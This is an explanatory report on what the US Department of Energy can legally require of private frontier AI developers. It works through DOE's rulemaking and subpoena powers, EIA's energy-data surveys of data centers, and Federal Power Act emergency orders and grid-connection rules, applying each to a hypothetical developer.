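# What the US Department of Energy can legally require of private frontier AI developers

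## What the Department of Energy is and where a federal agency's power over a company comes from

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is the cabinet department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds much of its research in the physical sciences and runs most federal energy programs. It is also often proposed as the department to test and secure the most capable AI models. The companies that train those models, known as frontier AI developers, are private. To get something from a private company, a federal department needs either the company's consent or a law that lets it compel the company. Congress has passed no law that puts AI developers under DOE's general supervision, so the Secretary of Energy can make demands of them only under statutes written for other purposes, such as those covering weapons secrets, nuclear exports, electricity shortages and wartime production.

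### The department and its parts

Congress created DOE with the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977, and the department opened on October 1 of that year. According to DOE's history, it combined two separate lines of federal work. One was the design, building and testing of nuclear weapons, which began with the wartime Manhattan Project and passed after 1946 to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The other was a loose collection of energy programs that the energy crisis of the 1970s had made urgent. The Atomic Energy Commission had also regulated commercial nuclear power, but in 1974 Congress moved that work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate agency that licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials and does not answer to the Secretary of Energy.

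Most of the department's activity still relates in some way to the nuclear weapons complex, according to Poneman's *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. Poneman, the department's deputy secretary from 2009 to 2014, counts about 14,000 federal officials who, at least in theory, supervise more than 95,000 contractors.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for DOE's weapons work. The U.S. Code (2014) defines it as a "separately organized agency" within the department. The U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* puts the head of NNSA in charge of its budget, its legal work and the contracts for the weapons laboratories, and lets the head set policies for NNSA alone unless the Secretary disapproves them. But the head is also a DOE under secretary and, according to a Department of Energy (2024) copy of the governing law, is subject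 to the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control", which the Secretary may delegate only to the Deputy Secretary. The Secretary therefore controls how NNSA uses any power it may have over a company, and NNSA is not a second regulator that reports separately to Congress.

Private organizations operate all but one of DOE's 17 national laboratories under contract, including NNSA's three (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). A laboratory can test a model that a company provides, but it cannot order the company to provide one, because its director runs a research institution on the government's behalf and has no regulatory authority.

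The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is a regulator formally within DOE. Under the U.S. Code, it has five members, licenses hydroelectric dams, and reviews rates for electricity and natural gas. The Code also exempts the commissioners and their staff from supervision or direction by any other part of the department, so the Secretary of Energy cannot tell FERC how to rule.

The President may now be able to remove FERC's members without cause. A statute protects them from removal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the equivalent protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Court did not decide FERC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes provisions like FERC's as on "precarious legal footing". According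 to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices expected both FERC and the NRC to lose their independence. That would change who controls the commissions' powers, but it would not give either commission a power over AI that it lacks today.

### Why people propose it for frontier AI

The case for DOE rests on what it already has. Poneman points to nearly 80 years of keeping nuclear secrets, a contractor workforce used to doing so, and expertise in the electricity supply that AI needs. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that the department ran the world's three fastest supercomputers as of September 2025 and uses AI in assessing the nuclear risks of other organizations' proprietary models. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model,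 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. The nuclear testing is hard to do elsewhere, because a tester who isn't allowed to know how a weapon works can't tell whether a model has described one correctly. Taylor's *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (2023) reports that the laboratories were already seeking a large AI program from Congress in August 2023, and sponsors of a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress cited the department's classified data as a reason to build frontier models there. However, *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that putting commercial AI work close to nuclear weapons work creates places where an intruder seeking a company's model could also collect intelligence about the weapons work.

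None of these assets is a legal power. Poneman himself wants Congress to pass comprehensive AI legislation modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Such a law would hardly be necessary if the department could already set the rules.

### From a statute to an enforceable demand

A binding demand on a company depends on four links, and a company that wants to resist needs to break only one of them.

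The first is a statute. An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. FERC can block a dam on a navigable river by refusing it a license, but it cannot block a chip factory this way because Congress never required chip factories to have a FERC license. Much litigation over agency power is about how broadly to read old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, judges look for clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency claim a power of great economic and political significance.

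The next step is delegation, the assignment of the power to a particular official. A statute may give a power to the Secretary of Energy, to FERC, or to the President, who may then delegate it. Saying that "DOE can do" something obscures who holds the power. The Secretary cannot use FERC's authority over rates, and he can use the powers Congress gave to the President only if a President has delegated them to him.

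The official then has to use the power in a form that creates a duty, such as a rule or an order. A rule sets a standard for a class of companies, and an agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments before issuing one. An order requires a named party to do something or to stop. A strategy document, a speech or a letter of concern creates no duty, however firmly it is worded.

The last link is a consequence for refusing, usually a fine, a court injunction, the loss of a license or a criminal prosecution. This also needs a basis in statute. Even FERC's subpoena power depends on statute, because when the commission carries out one of its functions, it has only the investigative powers "authorized by the law under which such function is exercised". If a demand has the first three links but not the fourth, a company can ignore it and face only some bad publicity.

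The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) illustrates these links, in an example from *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress (Richards 2021). The Act authorized "the President" to allocate materials and to require companies to put defense contracts first. In April 2020, when the pandemic threatened meat supplies, President Trump found that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria and signed an executive order delegating his powers over them to the Secretary of Agriculture. That order completed the second link. To bind a particular packing plant, the Secretary would still have had to issue a rule or an order that covered it, and to use the Act's penalties if the plant refused.

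### What an executive order can and cannot do

The meat order had legal force because it was based on a statute. An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to people who work for him, and it has the force of law only when he is using a power from the Constitution or Congress. Richards notes that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

The leading case on executive action without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure, so the President was in effect making law. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson,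 who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight" and the result is hard to predict. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other methods of seizure that Truman had not used.

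If a President told the Secretary of Energy to stop a company from releasing a new AI model and cited no statute, his lawyers would have to argue from the "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. They would want to rely on *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court upheld a President's withdrawal of public land without specific authority from Congress, because Congress had known of at least 252 earlier such orders and let them stand. But that case concerned the government's own land, and Presidents have no comparable record of blocking software releases on their own authority. To challenge the order, the company would usually ask a court to stop the officials who try to carry it out, and would not need to sue the President.

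Inside the government, by contrast, presidential directives carry considerable force. In June 2026 President Trump directed the Secretary of Energy, with the defense and intelligence chiefs, to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive gives the Secretary a task but doesn't require companies to cooperate. Executive Order 14409, which the President signed three days earlier, likewise only invites developers to submit their models for review. Presidents can also easily revoke such directives. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

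### Requiring, attaching conditions and asking

Much of what DOE gets from AI companies it gets without compulsion, and from the outside the result can look like regulation.

An agency requires something of a company when it imposes a duty that applies whether or not the company wants anything from the government. All four links have to hold.

The department can also attach conditions to a benefit. It has announced plans to partner with private developers that would build AI data centers on DOE land. A lease for such a site could require physical security measures or access for government testers, though a company could avoid those terms by building on private land. Conditions also need a legal basis, but a less demanding one. In his first term, President Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.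 A federal appeals court ruled against him because Congress, which controls spending, had not authorized the condition.

An agency needs almost no legal authority to ask a company to do something, and the company can decline. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as the weak point of the 2026 order, because coverage will have gaps if major developers don't participate. A company that signs an agreement is bound by it, but only to the terms it accepted.

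Public accounts often do not distinguish between these categories. The same Congressional Research Service brief says that the Administration required the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it names no statute. Without knowing the statute and the official who invoked it, a reader cannot tell whether this was a legal order or a request that the company chose not to refuse.

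### The example company and the four demands

To compare very different statutes, this report applies each one to the same imaginary company. The company has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government above the same threshold. The company holds no nuclear material and has no contract, grant or lease from DOE.

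Those last two facts rule out the most obvious sources of authority. A company that enriches uranium is subject to nuclear licensing whatever else it does, and a DOE contractor has already agreed to DOE's terms. Because this company is neither, DOE has to find its authority in what the company does as an AI developer. The company is still within reach of some energy or nuclear laws, because it uses a great deal of electricity and its model has learned from text that includes nuclear physics.

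Proposals for federal oversight of frontier AI mostly consist of four demands on developers, each of which requires a different kind of power.

| Demand | What the example company would have to do | Power that would normally support it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the government of a model | Report that the model exists, how much computing went into it and what it can do | Authority to collect information from private companies |
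| Give access for testing | Let DOE or laboratory staff run the model, perhaps before the public can | Authority to inspect, or to compel a company to provide a service |
| Adopt security measures | Protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to a government standard | Authority to set binding standards |
| Delay or withhold release | Keep the model from customers until a set date or an official's approval | Authority to license or to prohibit |

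A legal power that supports one demand may not support another. The power to collect figures from a company does not by itself let an agency send in its own testers, and the power to inspect a product does not by itself let it keep the product off the market. The consequences of refusal also differ. A fine can deal with a late report afterwards, but a penalty imposed after a model's weights are stolen or publicly released does not recover the copies, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. To enforce demands about security or release, the department would therefore need a power it could use in advance.

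## General powers under the DOE Organization Act and the energy statutes

The DOE Organization Act gave the Secretary general powers to make rules and issue subpoenas, but only to carry out functions that Congress has assigned. None of the department's non-nuclear functions covers AI models. Some do cover private companies, and one lets the department collect information from large energy users, which now include data centers.

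### What Congress put into the department

The *Department of Energy Organization Act* (1977) opens with findings that describe a growing energy shortage and dependence on foreign supplies as a serious threat to national security. It then lists 19 purposes for the new department, none of which concerns computing. They include managing energy research, running a central energy data program, distributing fuel in a shortage and taking over the government's nuclear weapons work. Congress mentioned national security in the findings because it feared running short of energy, which weakens any argument that the reference supports a broad DOE role in AI. The list of purposes also gives officials no power to order anyone to do anything, though courts use it to interpret the sections that grant such power.

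Most of the department's powers came from older agencies. The Act moved functions to the Secretary from the Federal Energy Administration, which had managed fuel shortages since 1974, and from parts of the Interior, Commerce and Navy departments, among others. It defines "function" to include duties and obligations as well as powers, so the Secretary took over each power with its existing limits. What the Secretary can require of a company therefore still depends on the older statute that granted the power.

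### Rules and subpoenas

The Act's general rulemaking section, section 7254, lets the Secretary issue only "procedural and administrative rules and regulations" that he considers necessary to manage the "functions now or hereafter vested in him" (U.S. Code, *Rules and regulations*, 2014). Such rules typically settle how to apply for a permit or what a hearing involves. If Congress gave the Secretary authority over AI models, the word "hereafter" would let him write procedures for it without a new rulemaking section, but until then he has no such authority for the procedures to implement.

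The department's own practice fits this reading. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the authority line for DOE's natural gas import and export rules, which lists the laws behind them, cites the general rulemaking section alongside section 3 of the Natural Gas Act, which requires exporters to seek approval. Congress has also written separate rulemaking powers for particular programs. For appliance energy efficiency, the U.S. Code's *Rules* authorizes the Secretary to issue whatever rules he "deems necessary to carry out the provisions of this part". That wording omits the limit to procedural and administrative matters, but it applies only to the efficiency program.

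*Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973) would give the department only weak support for claiming that section 7254 authorizes any rule that serves the purposes of the DOE Organization Act. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a consumer credit rule because it was reasonably related to the purposes of the law that authorized it. But Congress had told the Federal Reserve to write rules carrying out the purposes of that law, which already regulated lenders. Section 7254 contains no such instruction, and the Act mainly arranges offices and transfers functions.

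Section 7255, the subpoena section, similarly gives the Secretary the investigative powers of the Federal Trade Commission, including the power to demand documents and testimony, for the functions that the Act gives or transfers to him. DOE could use it to demand copies of contracts from a company seeking to export gas. If DOE subpoenaed the example company for its model's safety test results, it would have to tell a court which of these functions the results were for before the court would order the company to comply.

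### Licenses and product standards outside nuclear energy

DOE has some licensing or inspection powers outside nuclear matters, including a power to hold back a whole industry's projects.

Natural gas exports are the clearest case of DOE's power to approve private activity in advance. A company needs an order from DOE before it can send gas abroad, and DOE can refuse if it finds that the export would be inconsistent with the public interest. For most countries that have a free trade agreement with the United States, DOE must approve without delay. In January 2024 the Biden administration paused decisions on new exports of liquefied gas to other countries, and the pause lasted until a federal judge in Louisiana stayed it that July. DOE would need this kind of advance power to require a delay in an AI release, but this one covers only natural gas crossing the border.

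DOE also issues permits for power lines that cross the Canadian or Mexican border. Its authority to do so comes from executive orders, starting with one that President Eisenhower signed in 1953. The Federal Power Act separately requires approval to export electricity. DOE considers the effect on grid reliability, among other things, and can attach conditions to a permit. An AI developer would need a permit only if it built its own line across the border, for example to bring Canadian hydropower to a data center, and could avoid this by connecting to the domestic grid.

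The energy efficiency program comes closest to the four demands of notification, access for testing, a binding standard and a power to keep a product off the market. It covers appliances such as refrigerators and air conditioners, not AI models. Before selling a covered product, a manufacturer must report to DOE that it meets the standard for energy use. DOE can require the manufacturer to supply units for testing. A product that fails may not go on sale, and DOE can impose a fine for each unit or ask a court for an injunction.

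DOE would have to show that a frontier model is a covered product before applying the program to it. The program covers types of energy-using equipment that Congress listed or that the Secretary added under criteria in the statute. Software is not equipment, and even if it were, DOE could only write a standard for its energy use or efficiency. A limit on electricity per query, for example, would not protect model weights from theft. The program does apply to some data center equipment, such as computer room air conditioners, but the duties fall on the manufacturer of that equipment.

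### The power to collect energy information

One inherited power, collecting energy data, does reach AI developers through their own activities, because they use so much electricity. It comes from the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. According to the U.S. Code, the Federal Energy Administration's functions passed to the Secretary of Energy when Congress abolished the agency. The Secretary delegates data collection to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistical agency, but may also retain the power. EIA's head can collect or analyze information without approval from anyone else in the department.

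Under the U.S. Code, the duty to report falls on people who own or operate facilities or business premises and are engaged in any phase of energy supply "or major energy consumption". The Code sets no numerical threshold for "major". A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 80,000 American homes, so its operator would have difficulty arguing that it falls outside the phrase. EIA's long-running survey of energy use in manufacturing already covers companies because they consume energy, whether or not they sell any, and EIA (2026) proposed an annual version.

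EIA can also verify the information it receives. Under the U.S. Code, it may inspect business premises at reasonable times, sample any stocks of fuel, copy the records from which a company compiled its energy figures, and question people. It can also subpoena testimony and documents. A second 1974 law requires regular reports only from companies that produce, process or distribute energy, according to the U.S. Code's *Reporting of Energy Information*. But the U.S. Code allows officials with credentials and a written notice to enter "any business premise or facility" to verify energy information. DOE therefore has a non-nuclear inspection power that reaches data centers, subject to the constitutional limits on any government inspection.

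EIA's power to collect information depends on the subject of that information. The U.S. Code's *Administrator's information-gathering power* covers data "relating to the purposes of this chapter", which concern the supply, price and use of energy. The subpoena power has the same limit. The U.S. Code lists "all information, documents, reports, answers, records" and more, but EIA can demand only material that the rest of the section lets it obtain.

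### The data center survey

EIA has been slow to use this power on data centers. It piloted a survey of 50 data center buildings as part of its 2018 study of commercial buildings, but could not produce reliable figures. Its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that EIA would need a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation.

In January 2024 EIA used the same 1974 power to order about 80 cryptocurrency miners, which also run warehouses full of computers, to report their electricity use. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to take public comments and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before sending a form to ten or more people, but EIA had obtained emergency approval instead. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group sued. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey because EIA had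 probably not shown an emergency, and EIA agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received. The case did not decide whether miners are major energy consumers.

EIA began with voluntary requests to data center companies. In March 2026, it launched three pilot studies and identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and the District of Columbia (EIA 2026). It asked each company for figures on at least one site, including electricity use, cooling and "server metrics". EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that April that the type of OMB approval it had used required the answers to be voluntary (EIA 2026).

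Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory annual survey, and Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that EIA planned one. On November 27, 2026, EIA published a notice for a new annual form, EIA-872, covering every data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. But the notice leaves open whether filing will be mandatory and doesn't list the questions, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend almost nine hours each on the form every year, or 12,200 hours in total. It is taking comments until January 26, 2027, and needs OMB's approval before it can use the form.

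The definition of a data center is broad enough to include the places where companies train frontier models. It covers separate buildings or marked-off areas for servers and their cooling and backup power, as well as campuses of several buildings that share those systems, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

*Information is Power* (2026), a report from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, urged Congress to direct EIA to require data centers to report their electricity use. Congress instead placed the duty on utilities in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, described the bill as making utilities report separately the electricity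 they sell to data centers. EIA must add computing sites to Form 861, an annual report that utilities already file. The government will get some of the figures even if a developer never fills in a form, but a utility knows only how much power it delivered, not what the computers did with it.

### What a data center operator could have to report

If the example company trained its model in its own 100-megawatt data center and EIA made the new form mandatory, the company would have to report the site's electricity use, and probably its cooling systems, backup generators and some details of its servers. All of this relates directly to energy. If the company instead rented computers from a cloud provider, the provider would operate the site and file the form, and the company might have nothing to report.

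EIA would learn little about the model from the annual electricity figure. A training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run would use around 100 million kilowatt-hours. The site could use nearly nine times as much in a year. EIA couldn't tell from the total alone whether the company had trained a new model or spent the whole year answering customers' questions with an old one.

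EIA could ask more revealing questions and still be asking about energy. In its manufacturing survey, it asks factories to divide their energy use among purposes such as heating materials and driving machines. On a data center form, it could similarly ask how much electricity went to training models and how much to running them. It might also ask how much computing the site did, because measuring efficiency requires knowing both the energy used and the work done. That question would bring the form close to the notification that President Biden's 2023 order required. The company would object most strongly to a question about each model, since EIA can measure a building's efficiency from totals for the whole building.

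The records behind these answers are harder to classify. A training log may record how long thousands of chips ran, how much power they drew, how the company trained the model, and how well it was learning. If the company used the log to compile its energy figures, EIA's power to copy records arguably covers it. The company would offer only the power readings, and it would have a good argument for removing the rest, which is not energy information.

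The power does not cover model weights, training text or safety test results. These contain no measurement of the energy used in computing, so EIA does not need them to verify an electricity figure. EIA might want to know how many kilowatt-hours a safety test used, but whether the model gave useful advice on building a weapon is irrelevant to energy statistics. An inspector who may enter the building to check meters and records therefore has no right to run the model.

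This power therefore lets DOE require a limited form of notification and send inspectors into a developer's building, but it does not give testers access to the model. DOE also cannot use it to require security measures or a delayed release, because those demands need more than a power to collect information.

### Penalties and confidentiality

A court can order a company that ignores a mandatory form or a subpoena to comply, and can punish it for contempt if it disobeys. The company can also face civil fines, which Congress originally capped at $2,500 per violation and which inflation adjustments have raised to a maximum above $10,000. EIA has warned companies that it can count each day as a separate violation, which would bring the total to around $4 million a year. That is a small amount for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so the court order is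 the more serious threat. Neither the order nor the fines apply if EIA skips OMB approval, because the Paperwork Reduction Act protects people from penalties for ignoring a form that lacks a valid OMB number.

How the government may use the answers depends on how EIA collects them. EIA proposes to conduct the new survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish only combined figures. Under that law, an agency that promises to use answers only for statistics can't use them to regulate or prosecute the company that gave them. An employee who deliberately discloses a company's answers commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Even if a company's answers showed that it had probably begun a very large training run, EIA could not give its name to officials who wanted to test the model.

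EIA could collect the data without making that promise. The 1974 energy laws protect trade secrets from publication, but they allow other federal agencies and congressional committees to obtain some confidential information for their own work. A survey on those terms would be more useful for overseeing AI developers, but companies would have more reason to challenge it in court and to answer as narrowly as they could. EIA's earlier pilot had already shown how much its statistics depend on companies' cooperation.

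## Orders about electricity supply to data centers

The Secretary of Energy has two powers over the electricity that AI training depends on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary order companies to generate or deliver power in an emergency. Section 403 of the DOE Organization Act lets the Secretary propose a rule about the grid, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must then consider. Neither power lets the Secretary lawfully stop a training run because the model looks dangerous, or make a grid connection depend on AI safety measures.

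### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Congress gave the emergency power to FERC's predecessor in 1935 and moved it to the Secretary of Energy in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The Secretary can therefore use it without FERC's agreement, although the U.S. Code still refers to "the Commission". Under the Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, he can act during a war, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". He does not have to give notice or hold a hearing first.

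An order can require temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. The section does not list who must obey, but DOE has directed its orders at power plant owners, utilities and the regional grid operators that run high-voltage networks. If the parties cannot agree on who pays, the Secretary can set the terms after a hearing. A company that disobeys risks civil penalties, which Congress set at up to $1 million a day.

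The orders must be temporary, but Congress set a fixed time limit, 90 days, only for orders that may conflict with environmental law. The Secretary can renew such an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. A company is not liable for breaking an environmental rule if it had to do so to comply with the order.

DOE used renewals heavily in 2025. That May, it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, days before its owner planned to close it, and renewed the order when it expired. Michigan's attorney general challenged DOE in a federal appeals court, arguing that a closure planned years in advance is not an emergency. DOE's regulations support a broader reading, under which a long shortage caused by poor planning can count as an emergency. The dispute matters for AI because DOE expects data center growth to contribute to shortages. If a forecast shortage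 is enough, the Secretary could declare an emergency over data center demand well before any blackout.

### Backup generators at data centers

In January 2026, DOE used the power on data centers themselves. As Winter Storm Fern approached, Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use backup generators at data centers and other large sites (DOE, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). Two days later, he authorized ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to deploy those generators (DOE, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026). On January 26, DOE issued similar orders to Duke Energy in the Carolinas and to PJM, the country's largest grid operator, whose territory includes Northern Virginia.

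The Texas order ran from January 24 to January 27 and exempted generators serving a critical need, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). DOE estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation but reported much smaller amounts in use. Backup generators supplied about 300 megawatts in Florida on February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*, which also reports that hundreds of Publix grocery stores ran theirs.

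A data center that switches to its own generators frees grid power for other customers, and its computers keep running. The winter orders therefore changed where data centers got their electricity without requiring anyone to stop computing.

### Could an emergency order stop a training run?

Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require only measures that supply electricity. It does not expressly allow the Secretary to disconnect customers or order them to use less. But DOE could argue that delivering scarce electricity to homes means taking it from other customers. Grid operators already cut off some customers in a severe shortage to prevent a wider blackout, and the Congressional Research Service describes the authority as covering almost any temporary change to the operation of the electricity system. If a heat wave left a region short of electricity, the Secretary could reasonably argue that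 section 202(c) allows an order to serve data centers last.

Such an order would probably not delay a large training run for long. The example run would use around 100 million kilowatt-hours, which would take a 100-megawatt data center about six weeks. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one, so a cut as long as the Texas order would delay the run by about three days. To stop the run for months, the Secretary would need evidence that the shortage had lasted that long.

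The Secretary could not rely on the danger of the model instead. The words "other causes" widen the possible causes of an electricity emergency, but the order must still be the supply measure that "will best meet the emergency". Generating or transmitting more power would not reduce the danger from a model that can help someone build a weapon.

The section also refers to the "public interest", but the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), when civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to ban job discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Court held that "public interest" in the power and gas laws means plentiful supplies at reasonable prices, and does not authorize the regulator to pursue the general welfare. If preventing discrimination fell outside the phrase, AI safety very likely does too. Officials would also take a legal risk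 if they cited a power shortage when their real concern was the AI model. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived.

The Secretary would have a better case if someone were using AI to attack the grid. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act allows the President to declare a grid security emergency when a cyberattack or physical attack on the grid is under way or imminent. The Secretary can then order measures to protect critical parts of the grid for up to 15 days at a time, and those orders can bind users of that infrastructure as well as its owners. If an attacker were running a model in an American data center to break into utilities, the Secretary could argue for cutting off the site's electricity. The Secretary could not use this authority against a model merely because it could carry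 out such an attack.

Before challenging a section 202(c) order in a federal appeals court, a company would have to ask DOE for a rehearing within 30 days. The order stays in force unless DOE or the court suspends it. A three-day order would usually expire before any judge ruled on it, so a developer could lose some computing time even if the order was legally weak. A company would have much more opportunity to challenge an order that the Secretary kept renewing.

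### The Secretary's power to propose rules to FERC

Section 403 works more slowly and leaves the decision to FERC. The Secretary can propose a rule on any matter within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline by which FERC must take final action, but the commissioners can reject the proposal. In 2017 Secretary Rick Perry proposed a rule to support power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, mainly coal and nuclear plants. All five commissioners voted against it in January 2018, including four whom President Trump had appointed. Such a refusal may be less likely if the President can now remove commissioners at will.

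On October 23, 2025, Secretary Wright used section 403 to propose rules for connecting "large loads" (sites that draw more than 20 megawatts) to the interstate transmission system. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* invited comments on ideas including faster studies for customers willing to reduce their electricity use when asked, and charging customers the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. These ideas concern the speed, cost and reliability of connections, not what a customer does with its computers. In April 2026, FERC (2026) promised to act by June.

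On June 18, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of issuing a national rule. The orders told them to justify their existing rules or explain how they would change them. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted. The law firm White & Case notes in *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* that FERC declined to claim any new jurisdiction over the connection of large loads and left the national proceeding open for regions without one of these operators.

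The orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that draws at least 50 megawatts and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The example company's 100-megawatt data center would qualify. FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), cites a forecast that PJM's peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them.

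On October 9, FERC rejected most of grid operator PJM's plan to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). The commission found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. DOE only commented in PJM's case. It suggested tracking whether each project enters service, so that the right customers pay for new power plants. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) calls the filing rare.

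Most recently, grid operators filed their reforms in November. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible electricity use, customers that bring their own power supply, and clearer costs.

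### AI safety terms as a condition of connection

The Secretary might use section 403 to propose that a data center could connect to the grid only if its developer let DOE test new models and protected their weights to a government standard. FERC would have to find a basis for the rule in the Federal Power Act, which covers interstate transmission, wholesale sales and practices that directly affect the rates for either. In the PJM order, FERC explained that studying a new connection directly affects rates because the study determines which grid upgrades customers will pay for. A model's answers to questions about weapons do not directly affect those rates.

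The Act also prohibits undue discrimination between customers. Two 100-megawatt sites with the same pattern of use place the same burden on the grid, even if one trains AI and the other streams films. A rule that denied a connection only to the AI site would need a justification related to electricity. Even arguments about reliability have had limited success. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could reject large loads, and FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider.

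FERC can address a data center's effects on the grid. According to White & Case, the June orders call for hourly forecasts of a site's demand, live measurements of its use, and equipment for disconnecting it remotely, at the customer's expense. Requiring that equipment to be secured against hackers would fit FERC's role, but requiring model weights to be secured would not, because their theft does not affect the power supply. The forecasts would give limited notice of when a very large site planned to begin operating, but they would go to a grid operator or utility and would not describe the model. The disconnection equipment could physically stop a training run, but an operator could lawfully use it only for grid-related reasons.

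States hold much of the remaining authority. FERC acknowledged in the PJM order that states decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power to retail customers, and where a large project may be built. A data center that buys electricity from a local utility mostly does so on terms that state regulators approve. The Secretary cannot order those regulators to add AI conditions, and a utility that must follow approved terms cannot add them on its own. FERC has even less authority in most of Texas, where it does not regulate wholesale sales within ERCOT.

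A developer could avoid connection terms by generating its own power. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines at its Memphis data center to supply part of its electricity. FERC can still partly regulate a site that shares a grid connection with a power plant, and under the June orders such sites could be charged for some grid services even when they draw no power from the grid. A completely separate site would have no connection for FERC to regulate, but its generators might still be subject to a section 202(c) order in a shortage, since that section covers both generation and temporary connections.

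### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), it would amend a 1978 law to require states to consider a standard that makes data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. States would have to start considering it within one year and finish within two, but could then decline to adopt it. The bill would not change the Secretary's emergency power or FERC's control over section 403 proposals. The bill is not law. On September 30, a Senate motion to take it up won 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

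A bill in Congress, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would force AI companies to pay their grid costs, according to Lavelle (2026) in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*. Higher electricity costs alone are unlikely to stop a frontier developer. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the example training run would use about $8 million of electricity. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost around $140 million, so doubling the power bill would add only about 6 percent to that.

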